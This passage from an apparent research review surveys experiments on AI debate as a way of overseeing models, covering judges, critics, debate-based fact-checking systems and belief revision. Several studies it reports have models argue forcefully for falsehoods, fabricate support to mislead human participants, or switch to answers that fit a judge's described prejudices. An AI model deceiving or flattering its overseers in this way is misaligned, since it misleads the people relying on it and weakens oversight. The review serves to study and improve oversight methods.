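In the successful pairings, the judge did as well after the critic's opening alone as after the full debate, and reached the same verdict both ways on 94–99% of problems. In the Claude pairing, once the proposer had written its answer, judging a puzzle cost about $0.76 with only the critic's opening and $1.55 with the full debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a cheaper routine in which one model answers, an independent critic checks the answer once, and the judge decides.

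Rebuttals may help more on tasks other than judging programs, because a critic can usually demonstrate the fault in a wrong program in one speech. In the Halvern debate, by contrast, the opponent produced the decisive sentence only after the defender suggested that the 400 houses stood in another village. Rebuttals could also matter in training, where a proposer might learn to answer differently if its answers receive replies, but these experiments did not train any models.

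The critic here is more like a reviewer than an opponent, because it may agree with the proposer and isn't trying to win. The proposers were also trying to solve the problems, so the results are good evidence that an independent check can expose honest mistakes, but weaker evidence for the claim behind the 2018 game that competition makes lying a losing strategy. The provable protocols also give the two sides different jobs, but their proofs rely on the second debater's incentive to find errors.

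### A neutral explainer against a confident advocate

Debaters can also differ in how they are allowed to argue. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave one model the right answer to a question and told it to explain the answer neutrally. A second model had to defend a falsehood forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. For example, when the question is whether sharks can get cancer, the first model says yes, and the second insists that sharks' unique immune system protects them. Each model wrote once, with no rebuttal. The judge then chose an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

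The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The same model played all three roles, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the length limit from 30 to 300 words.

They call the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood the *persuasion override rate*. A second measure weights each verdict by the judge's confidence:

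CW-POR = (total confidence on wrong verdicts) / (total confidence on all verdicts)

Suppose two judges each get three of ten questions wrong, so both have an override rate of 30%. If the first judge's confidence is 0.8 on each wrong verdict and 0.4 on each right one, its CW-POR is 2.4 / 5.2, or 46%. If the second judge's confidence is 0.4 on each wrong verdict and 0.8 on each right one, its CW-POR is 1.2 / 6.8, or 18%. The second judge would be much safer to use, because a person could send its low-confidence verdicts for another check.

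Most models had their lowest CW-POR when each side wrote 90–120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers gave the judge too little detail and longer ones gave the advocate more room for rhetoric, though they did not test this explanation. Most models did worse on ordinary questions than on those written to trick a model. Phi-4, one of the two largest, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong.

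The true side was always neutral and the false side always emotional, so the experiment cannot show how much of the judges' error came from style and how much from the difficulty of the question. A fuller design would also include a forceful defence of the truth and a neutral statement of the falsehood. The override rate also counts every wrong verdict, including those on questions the judge would have got wrong without any arguments. Still, fact-checkers often face this mismatch between a cautious correction and a confident falsehood, and the explainer here had no chance to rebut the advocate's case.

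### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

A debater assigned a false claim may believe it, in which case it isn't lying and may argue as well as its opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They asked four models 300 moral and other contentious questions, five times each and then in reworded form, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. These questions have no agreed right answers, so the study measures persuasion and can't count false acceptances or false rejections.

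The researchers then told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with its view, and asked which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. This is a problem for open debate and open consultancy, which are most useful if a model chooses the answer it believes. A model given a description of its judge's prejudices may choose a false answer that fits them.

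The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such outlook and was told to be objective. All four debaters won more often when arguing for positions they believed. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those written against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The model also attacked the other side more in those arguments.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard, but the judge's own beliefs may be a simpler explanation. The judge, Haiku, chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, no matter which debaters were arguing. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' beliefs, they would have won more often when defending those beliefs, even without arguing better. This would also explain why another model, comparing the arguments one by one, could rate the losing ones higher.

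### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

The case for open consultancy depends on true answers being easier to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. The main test was the last conversation, about a question where the student had been unsure. In that conversation, the model always argued for the answer the student had not chosen.

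The model persuaded 76% of students who started with the wrong answer to accept the right one, and 82% of students who started with the right answer to accept a wrong one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The false rejection rate was therefore 24% and the false acceptance rate 82%. Students were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% after it.

Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth only when people were very confident in their initial answer. They found no advantage when the assistant stated an answer without discussing it. These results fit the objection to Roger's argument, at least for questions people find hard. If a model can argue equally well for either answer, training it to be convincing won't push it towards the true one.

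These conversations had no opponent, and two-sided debates between models have produced more encouraging results. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters and found that each was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues found the same for both their debaters and their consultants. However, their questions came with a story that contained the answer, whereas the students had to rely on intuition. No experiment described here has let the models choose their sides and tested the same people on the same questions with both one adviser and two opposed ones.

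### Who speaks last

Debaters can speak simultaneously, as the proposer and critic did, or take turns. If they take turns for three rounds, the second debater can answer all three of the first debater's speeches, but the first cannot answer the second's last speech.

Kenton and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. Carro and colleagues, using contentious questions, found that the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge favours the second speaker and the right side speaks second half the time. The judge will make more mistakes when the wrong side speaks second and fewer when the right side does, so average accuracy may hardly change even though speaking order decides many individual debates.

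This averaging doesn't help when the sides have different jobs. If the critic always speaks last, a judge who favours the last speaker will reject too many right answers, and if the proposer always speaks last, the judge will accept too many wrong ones. Simultaneous speeches remove the extra reply, but the judge still has to read one before the other. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than in other formats. Choosing the position at random stops this bias from favouring one side overall, but it doesn't make a single verdict more reliable.

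The order of answers also matters in group discussion. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement they call "Truth Last", which puts the copies with the right answer at the end of the list that the others read. This raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 22.8 points on both a logic task and a geometry task, and GPT-4o-mini's by 3.2 to 4.0 points. Putting the right answers first gave lower accuracy, but in some tests the copies still agreed more than they did with a random order. Copies can therefore end a discussion in agreement because of the order in which they read the answers.

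Nobody can use "Truth Last" on an open question, because it requires knowing the answer. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues gave the last position to the copy whose answer matched the most others. The gains were smaller, at 8.8 points for the small Qwen model on the logic task and 2.0 points for GPT-4o-mini. If most copies share a mistake, this method puts one of them in the most influential position.

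## Fact-checking systems built from debating models

At PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, fact-checkers challenge each other's ratings in meetings called "star chamber" sessions. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) based their system, DebateCV, on these meetings. Two models argue over a published claim, and a third gives the verdict. In this and similar systems built by other researchers, the judge can usually see all the evidence the debaters use, so debate can help only if the arguments help the judge interpret that evidence better or lead the system to find more.

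### From a text to a verdict

A typical system extracts the claims from a text, retrieves evidence about each one, has models argue over it and gives a verdict.

Extracting individual claims matters because one text can mix true and false statements. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a model they call the clerk to split a long answer into short claims and drop advice and opinions. An answer about the Zhuang, China's largest ethnic minority, yields one claim that they number more than 18 million and another that they live mainly in Guangxi and nearby provinces. The paper marks the first as false because the population is above 19 million. But "more than 18 million" is literally true, so the verdict still depends on how strictly the claim is read.

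PROClaim, which Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) describe in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, splits even a single claim into premises and runs a search for each. In one of its three runs, a poor choice of premises biased the search, and the system missed more of the false claims. The judges agreed with each other about as often as before, so the problem could not be detected from their votes.

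The systems differ most in how they retrieve evidence. DebateCV gives both debaters the same fixed set of documents. In Tool-MAD, by Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), one debater searches Wikipedia and the other searches the live web. Each gets three documents per query and can rewrite its query after reading the other's answer. PROClaim searches summaries of COVID-19 research for evidence on each side before the debate, then searches again in every round, when each debater names a gap in its own case. A model scores each item from the initial search for relevance and credibility, each from 0 to 1, and the system admits the item if the product of the two scores is above 0.5. Debate-to-Detect, by Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), doesn't search, so its debaters rely on what they learned in training.

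Having models argue over a claim is meant to stop the judge from settling on the first plausible document. He et al. give the example of a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. An earlier single-model checker retrieved a recent source that supported the figure, but rejected the claim because another source put the share at 36% in 2008. A debater assigned to support the claim would have had a reason to point out that the 36% figure was old. In their system, DebateCV, the debater supporting the claim speaks first and the opponent replies. The judge, which the paper calls the moderator, summarises each round and ends the debate when the arguments stop changing.

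Debate-to-Detect has four debaters on each side, one for each of four stages: opening statement, rebuttal, free debate and closing statement. Judgment is the fifth stage. PROClaim has a plaintiff's counsel for the claim, a defence counsel against it, a critic and expert witnesses. After the debate, the two counsel swap sides and argue the whole case again. Tool-MAD assigns no sides and prompts the debaters to aim for consensus, so it is closer to group discussion than to judged debate.

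DebateCV's judge chooses among "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". PROClaim takes a majority vote of three judges that use different models. Tool-MAD accepts the debaters' answer if they agree and both their answers pass two automatic checks. One check measures *faithfulness*, the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved documents support. The pass mark is 0.7, so an answer can pass with three unsupported statements out of ten. A judge decides only if the debaters haven't met these conditions after three rounds.

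In Debate-to-Detect, one judge summarises the debate and five others each score one criterion: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity or ethics. Each of the five divides seven points between the two sides, and because the total of 35 is odd, they can't tie. In a debate over whether drinking strong liquor prevents COVID-19, the side arguing that the claim was true lost 10 to 25.

Counting all five scores equally is risky, because a false article can be clear and polite. Suppose the side calling a false article real gets 2 points for factuality and 2 for source reliability, but 5 for reasoning, 6 for clarity and 5 for ethics. That side wins 20 to 15, even though the judges who scored factuality and source reliability both thought the article was fake.

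### What the published scores compare

The table compares each system's accuracy with that of the best method without debate in the same study. For DebateCV, it gives accuracy with automatically retrieved documents and compares untrained and trained methods separately.

| System | Test | With debate | Best without debate | Same evidence? | Same cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebateCV, untrained judge | 500 AVeriTeC claims | 57.4% | 57.0% (two cooperating models) | Yes | Not reported |
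| DebateCV, trained judge | 500 AVeriTeC claims | 72.0% | 70.2% (one trained model) | Yes | No |
| Debate-to-Detect | 4,834 posts from Weibo | 82.2% | 76.3% (one model revising its answer) | Yes, none retrieved | No |
| PROClaim | 120 COVID-19 claims | 81.7% | 85.8% (one model with search results) | No | No |
| Tool-MAD | 800 claims from four datasets | 71.0% (with GPT-4o-mini) | 66.1% (a different model, DeepSeek-R1, without search) | No | No |

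The rows differ in their claims, models and evidence, so they are not a ranking. Motger and colleagues count about a dozen interacting design decisions in any such system and warn that comparisons across studies are unreliable when researchers don't report those decisions.

Accuracy is also a weak measure of performance on AVeriTeC. In the 100-claim sample described earlier, a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. The share of refuted claims varies between samples, but DebateCV with an untrained judge (57.4%) and Tool-MAD (62.0% on its 200 AVeriTeC claims) are not clearly better than that program. Both studies report accuracy instead of macro-F1, which would be low for a judge that merely favoured the most common label.

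DebateCV has the best-controlled comparison, since it gave every method the same documents. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy was 52.2% for one model, 54.4% for a vote of three models, 57.0% for two cooperating models and 57.4% for debate. Replacing the retrieved documents with those that human fact-checkers had used raised accuracy to 75.8% for debate and 75.2% for cooperation. Better evidence therefore added about 18 points, while having the models debate rather than cooperate added less than one. Debate was also more accurate than the three-model vote and cost less, at 2.1 cents per claim against 2.8, partly because its debaters ran on a cheaper model. One model alone cost 0.6 cents.

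### Training the judge on synthetic debates

He and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. No large collection of real fact-checkers' debates exists, so they generated debates by running DebateCV on 3,068 claims that people had labelled. In the 2,148 cases the judge got right, they trained it to repeat its verdict and reasons. In the other 920, a "corrector" model that was given the human label wrote an explanation of how the debate led to that label, and they trained the judge to prefer this explanation to its own.

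With retrieved documents, the judge's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 72.0%. The best single model, trained on the same kind of claims without debates, reached 70.2%, but it had only the first of the judge's two training stages. After that stage alone, the debate judge scored 67.2%, three points below the single model. Its final advantage of about two points could therefore come from the second training stage and not from debate. Giving the single model the same second stage would show whether it does. With the human fact-checkers' documents, the debate judge scored 81.2% and the single model 80.4%.

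Part of the improvement probably came from learning how often fact-checkers use each label. With no documents, the trained judge was right 65.0% of the time, about what it might have scored by always answering "refuted". Knowing the label frequencies would help less on claims from a source where falsehoods are rarer. The corrected explanations could also teach the judge to give plausible reasons for verdicts that the debate doesn't support, because the corrector had to derive the right label from what the debaters said even if both had missed the decisive point.

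### Whether the argument or the extra evidence helps

Debate-to-Detect uses no retrieved evidence, so retrieval can't explain its gains. Han and colleagues compared it with a plain debate of the same number of rounds, which scored 77.0% on the Weibo posts. The plain debate had one judge instead of six, and no baseline without debate used a comparable number of model calls. Replacing the five scores with a single score for factuality lowered performance by 3.3 points. The choice of model mattered most at the judging stage.

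The system also did well on 596 Chinese news items published after GPT-4o's training data ended. It judged 83.9% correctly, compared with 78.7% for plain debate and 74.5% for a single model. Memory of the stories can't explain this result, but recognising the style of a rumour might, and that is a different skill from establishing whether the rumour is true. A debater can also invent a source, and the system has no record to check it against. When Han and colleagues reversed the speaking order in 200 debates, 12 verdicts changed.

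On 120 claims, PROClaim scored 81.7% and plain debate scored 71.7%, but PROClaim used about 11 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Its judges also had more evidence, with an average of 67.5 pieces compared with either 5.0 or 12.1 for plain debate (the paper's tables give both figures). A single call to GPT-5-mini with 19.3 pieces of evidence scored 85.8%. Its lead over PROClaim is only five claims, which is too small to show that the single model is better, but its larger lead over plain debate shows that plain debate was a weak baseline.

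Chowdhury and colleagues value PROClaim partly for the record it leaves. They give 95.8% as the accuracy it could reach in favourable conditions, counting a claim as correct if any of three runs got it right. By the same measure, tossing a coin three times for each claim would score 87.5%. Individually, the three runs scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. This spread is wider than the effect of removing any one component, so the ranking of the components is uncertain.

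Still, the component tests suggest that much of the improvement came from new evidence. Without searches during the debate, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, while agreement among the judges rose. Removing the side-swapping lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, but it also removed a fifth of the evidence, because the second debate prompted further searches. PROClaim's scoring rule is another problem for practical use. If the judges return "inconclusive", the system records the claim as supported, by analogy with the presumption of innocence. This always gave a usable answer in the tests, where every claim was either supported or refuted, but a fact-checker who adopted the rule would endorse claims for which nobody had found evidence.

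Tool-MAD gives clearer evidence that the choice of sources matters. With GPT-4o-mini, its average accuracy depended on what each debater could search:

| What the two debaters could search | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% |
| Both Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Both the web | 62.9% |
| One Wikipedia, the other the web | 71.0% |

Letting debaters rewrite their queries in response to each other added at most 2.5 points on any dataset. Jeong and colleagues did not test a single model with both search tools, so the eight-point gain from mixing sources may have little to do with debate. Their single-model baseline with a search tool averaged 44.0%, worse than the same model without one, which suggests it used the tool badly.

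Live search results can also contradict a benchmark's labels for good reasons. In one case, a debater found that a police chief named in a claim had recently died, so the claim was out of date, but the benchmark still labelled it as supported. A search may also turn up a fact-checker's published verdict on the claim, so that the debater only has to copy it.

### Claims that mislead by omission

RADAR, the system in *Debating the Unspoken* (2026), is designed for half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. A Halvern councillor might say that the town had removed its last lead mains by the end of 1962. The statement is accurate and the council minute supports it, but many listeners would conclude that no house still had lead pipes. Comparing the statement with the minute would not reveal the omission, so a checker has to work out what people would infer and then find the fact that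 would correct them.

As with the 1974 health report, an assigned opponent has a reason to keep looking for such a fact, but can find it only if the evidence contains it. Searching again during the debate gives the opponent another chance to find it.

The judge then has to decide whether the omission matters, because every claim leaves something out and an opponent can always object. DebateCV shows how the judge can get this wrong. With the Llama judge, a single model wrongly applied the label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence to 12.6% of the claims that belonged under other labels. After a debate, an untrained judge did so for 26.2%. He and colleagues suggest that the judge used the label to avoid contradicting either debater. Training cut the rate to 1.5%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the judge still recognised claims that really were cherry-picked.

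### Group discussion at equal cost

The design of many of these systems comes from Du and colleagues, who proposed group discussion in 2023 to improve factual accuracy as well as reasoning. The early gains are hard to credit to discussion alone, because three copies of a model answering over several rounds use far more computing than one copy answering once.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three copies of a small language model discussing for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on exam questions and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But they had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers, which used the same compute budget. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange.

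One longer attempt by a single model can also work as well as discussion. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% on difficult exam questions using 619 tokens, while discussion scored 60.7% using 17,401 tokens. The single model had a different prompt, which may explain some of its advantage.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, explain what discussion would need to do to beat a vote. The first possibility is that a minority of the copies start with the right answer and persuade the rest. The second is that the discussion produces a right answer that nobody had at the start. Against these gains, one has to count the questions on which the vote was right and the discussion spoils it:

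gain over voting = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*

*H* is the share of questions that only a minority of models answer correctly, *N* the share that no model answers correctly, and *V* the share that the vote gets right. Discussion leads to the right answer on a proportion *R* of the first group and *I* of the second, and to a wrong answer on a proportion *L* of the third.

Suppose a vote among the models gets 70 of 100 questions right. On 15 of the others, a minority of the models has the right answer, and on the remaining 15, none does. If discussion corrects 6 of the questions where a minority was right and 1 where no model was, but changes 4 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by 3 points. If it changed 8 of the 70 to wrong answers, accuracy would fall by 1 point.

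Zhao and colleagues found that discussion outperformed voting at a matched budget. Across eight tests with a small Qwen model, ordinary discussion averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 answers. Most of that difference came from one test of 60 questions about morality, on which discussion scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven tests, discussion was ahead by an average of 0.8 points.

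Discussion has had mixed results in fact-checking too. MAD-Fact has three evaluators with different roles, such as critic and scientist, who can search the web, discuss each claim and then vote. Ning and colleagues compared it with two single-model checkers on five datasets, with separate F1 scores for true and false claims. Using GPT-4o-mini, MAD-Fact had the best or joint-best F1 in eight of the ten comparisons. Using GPT-4o, it led in six. A version that stopped as soon as the evaluators agreed did worse because some early agreements were wrong and the evaluators couldn't reconsider them. The study didn't equalize computing costs between MAD-Fact and the single-model checkers.

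Fierce disagreement in a debate transcript is weak evidence that the models have reconsidered their answers, so readers of a fact-checking transcript shouldn't take it as a sign of careful checking. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Hostile instructions greatly reduced how often the models said they strongly agreed, but in at least 92% of comparisons their final answer was the same as their first. The questions had no correct answer, so changing sides wasn't necessarily an improvement.

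### Three copies reading the same evidence

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat on the narrower task of deciding whether supplied evidence supports a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and relations. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and then gave a second verdict. Two matching votes decided the case.

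The test used 1,950 examples from six benchmarks and repeated each one in all six speaking orders. The panel scored 8.5 points higher than a single GPT-5 mini on Wikipedia claims with subtle edits, 2.0 points higher on claims made by joining four others, and 4.4 points lower on scientific claims. The differences on the other three benchmarks were too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures don't isolate the effect of debate, because the panel used a different model from the single judge. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge instead, the panel lost its advantage on the Wikipedia claims and did slightly worse. Ji came closest to a controlled test on one of the six benchmarks, by hiding the earlier round from the panel. Accuracy was 78.8% when the round was hidden and 83.6% when the panel could see it. Reading the other members' arguments can therefore help, although a single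 GPT-5 mini scored 82.8% on the same benchmark.

Ji argues that the panel mostly changed how readily the system accepted claims, without adding new information. The panel accepted 76% of the supported Wikipedia claims, compared with 58% for the single judge, and rejected about as many unsupported ones. On another benchmark, the panel rejected more claims of both kinds than the single judge did. Second-round arguments were usually very similar in meaning to one from the first round.

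A majority vote corrects errors only if the judges make different ones. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of claims and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, of claims. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still wrong on 20%. The advocate's and domain expert's errors were strongly correlated on every benchmark (0.67 to 0.93). The skeptic's errors were less correlated with theirs on some benchmarks, but the other two could outvote it.

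Rewriting the roles had little effect. Ji used an automatic method to improve the prompts and tested seven alternatives on 120 new examples. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but this could be chance because Ji tried seven. The original panel and all seven alternatives got the same 49 examples wrong.

When all the models in a debate share the same evidence, no prompt can let them quote a decisive document that is missing from it. If the document is there but the model tends to misread it, a copy playing the skeptic may misread it in the same way. This fits the earlier finding that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at recognising right answers. PROClaim's judges agreed more and were less accurate without new searches, and Tool-MAD's debaters did best with different sources. Opposed debaters may therefore be most promising in fact-checking as a way to direct the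 search for evidence, but none of these studies compares that with a single model that can run the same number of searches.

### How the practical systems differ from the classical protocols

The four fact-checking systems borrow opposed debaters and a judge from the classical protocols, but they don't reward the debaters for winning. The debaters argue because they are prompted to. DebateCV is the only one of the four that trains a model for its task, and that model is the judge.

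Chowdhury and colleagues have PROClaim's debaters swap sides, reasoning that a capable debater who relies on evidence should be able to argue about equally well for either side. The classical debate game depends on the opposite, because the honest side can be expected to win only if the truth is easier to defend.

Judges in the practical systems also have to weigh a whole exchange, whereas the later classical protocols reduce the dispute to one small question for a person to answer. In the table, the 99-papers game is the protocol in which the second debater picks parts of the argument at random.

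| Method | Who is rewarded | Is honesty provably best? | What the judge checks | What happens to long arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 game | Both debaters, for winning | Only in an idealised version with a faultless judge and unlimited debaters | A short exchange that follows one line of argument | Debaters narrow the dispute, but a flaw neither can find may survive |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Both debaters, for winning | Yes, if people judge single steps reliably | The one step in dispute | The first debater must write out every step |
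| Prover-estimator debate | Both debaters, according to errors in the estimates | On average, for stable arguments | One small claim at the end | Fragile arguments tend to fail, even for true conclusions |
| 99-papers game | Both debaters, for winning | Yes, on each question, if the argument is stable enough | One small claim, picked at random | Fragile arguments lose, and deep ones need many repeated debates |
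| DebateCV | Only the judge, for matching human labels | No | The arguments of both sides | The judge ends the debate when the arguments repeat |
| Debate-to-Detect | Nobody | No | Five qualities of the debate, including clarity and ethics | The system condenses earlier speeches into summaries |
| PROClaim | Nobody | No | Both debates, the evidence and the search history | The debate stops after ten rounds, or sooner if progress stalls |
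| Tool-MAD | Nobody | No | The whole discussion and two automatic scores, if the debaters don't settle the claim | The judge decides after three rounds |

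## Whether debate corrects a judge's prior belief, in people and in models

When a debate is about a story the judge cannot read, the judge begins with almost no opinion about the answer. Fact-checkers and their readers often have one already, because many published claims concern familiar topics such as vaccines. A useful debate then has to correct the judges who are wrong without changing the minds of those who are right.

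### Measuring belief before the debate

If 60% of judges choose the right answer after a debate, they may have learned a lot from it, or 60% of them may have known the answer already. Comparing debate with direct answering accounts for what judges already knew but shows only the net effect, so it can't distinguish a debate that changed nobody's mind from one that corrected ten judges and misled another ten.

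Asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate separates the two effects:

accuracy after = *a* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *a* is the accuracy before the debate, *m* is the share of initially right judges whom the debate misleads, and *c* is the share of initially wrong judges whom it corrects. If 60 of 100 judges start out right, and the debate misleads 10% of them and corrects 30% of the other 40, then 54 + 12 = 66 end up right.

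A judge's belief about a topic can also differ from their belief about a particular claim. Someone who rightly thinks that masks protect against COVID-19 may still misjudge a claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. Two studies of debate have therefore asked judges about both kinds of belief.

### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and the judge could question them. In each consultancy, a single copy advised the judge. The models could cite reference sources, so they had some advantage over the judges in information as well as ability. The study collected 448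 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical judges, though the smaller lead is not statistically significant. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The groups differed in how they responded to consultants. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue for a wrong one, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of skeptical judges. Skeptical judges were almost as willing as mainstream ones to accept a correction from a consultant who was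 right.

The two groups also began within about two points of each other, so a judge's general outlook barely predicted whether they would get a particular claim right. The experiment shows that debate can correct mistakes about single claims among people with different outlooks, but not that it changed anyone's outlook.

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because it misled fewer judges who were already right. Among judges with low confidence in their first answer, debate misled 12% of those who had been right and consultancy misled 41%. Among the most confident, the figures were 13% and 27%. The two methods did not differ significantly in the share of wrong judges they corrected at any level of confidence, though consultancy corrected slightly more of the most confident ones.

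Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence. Their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

### Little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues' 2026 study used no hidden evidence. It covered ten little-known developments, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false in each pair. They analysed decisions by 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by models.

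One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true one said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one said that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The researchers required each debater to defend a consistent view of the whole topic, so the debater with the false statement had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the opening round, where neither debater could see the other's speech, this debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Its opponent cited Concorde, which began passenger service in 1976.

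People answered, read the debate, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but stayed roughly the same with consultancy. The table shows the published percentages as counts and adds results for five models that judged the same debates without being told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before → after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
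| People, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| People, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% → 91.3% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% → 84.8% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
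| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |

The human results match the pattern in the COVID-19 study. Consultancy corrected about as many wrong judges as debate did, but it misled four times as large a share of the judges who started out right. It also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

People in the debate condition happened to start ten points less accurate than those in consultancy, which left them more room to improve. They changed wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones. Random second guesses could also have raised their accuracy towards 50%, but would have changed right and wrong answers at similar rates.

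Judges who began with a false belief about the topic improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, so they were still wrong more often than right. With 45 people in that group, the change was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a debate to a related claim. After the debate about American policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related claims was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%. This result is encouraging, but guessing could have produced it.

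### Why most model judges gained less

Of the five models in the table, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly after debate, and it improved. Claude Sonnet 4's six-point fall after debate was not statistically significant, but its fall from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy was.

High starting accuracy explains much of the difference between people and models. Claude abandoned right answers at almost exactly the same rate as people did, but it started with many more of them. If the people in the study had started at 85% and changed their minds at the same two rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy too, to about 81% (0.85 × 0.895 + 0.15 × 0.352). Better-informed people might not change their minds at those rates, but the calculation shows why a rise from 41% and a fall from 85% are poor evidence that people and models respond differently to arguments.

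Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain how debates affected the models. Three small open models started between 68% and 74%, which left plenty of room to improve, but all three did worse after debates. The worst was Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments strongly influenced these models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Its average fell because it favoured whichever argument it read first.

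Carro and colleagues suggest that shared training data is another reason. The larger judges had probably seen most of these facts in training, so the debaters could tell them little new. This fits Khan and colleagues' result with stories hidden from the judges, where model judges started near chance and had more room to improve. A direct test would use events that the debaters had learned about in training but the judges hadn't.

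Models do not seem to have a general tendency to keep their initial answers. Claude corrected only 18% of its mistakes, but GPT-5.2 corrected 43%, more than people did. The counts are small, and each model judged nearly every claim twice, with the order of the arguments changed. Domain experts didn't check the statements, so a few of a model's apparent mistakes could be errors in the answer key.

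The researchers tried to give models false beliefs that debate could then correct. They told some judges to adopt a true view of the topic and others a false one. They also told the judges to rely only on that view and the debate, and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. With the false view, Claude's accuracy fell from 13.1% before debates to 8.1% after them, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

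These results are weak evidence of how a model revises its own mistakes. GPT-5.2 corrected many of its own errors but moved further from the truth when the error came from its instructions. A model that can answer correctly about Concorde but is told to believe otherwise may be role-playing, and a debate gives it more arguments to use in that role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have found the instructions contradictory.

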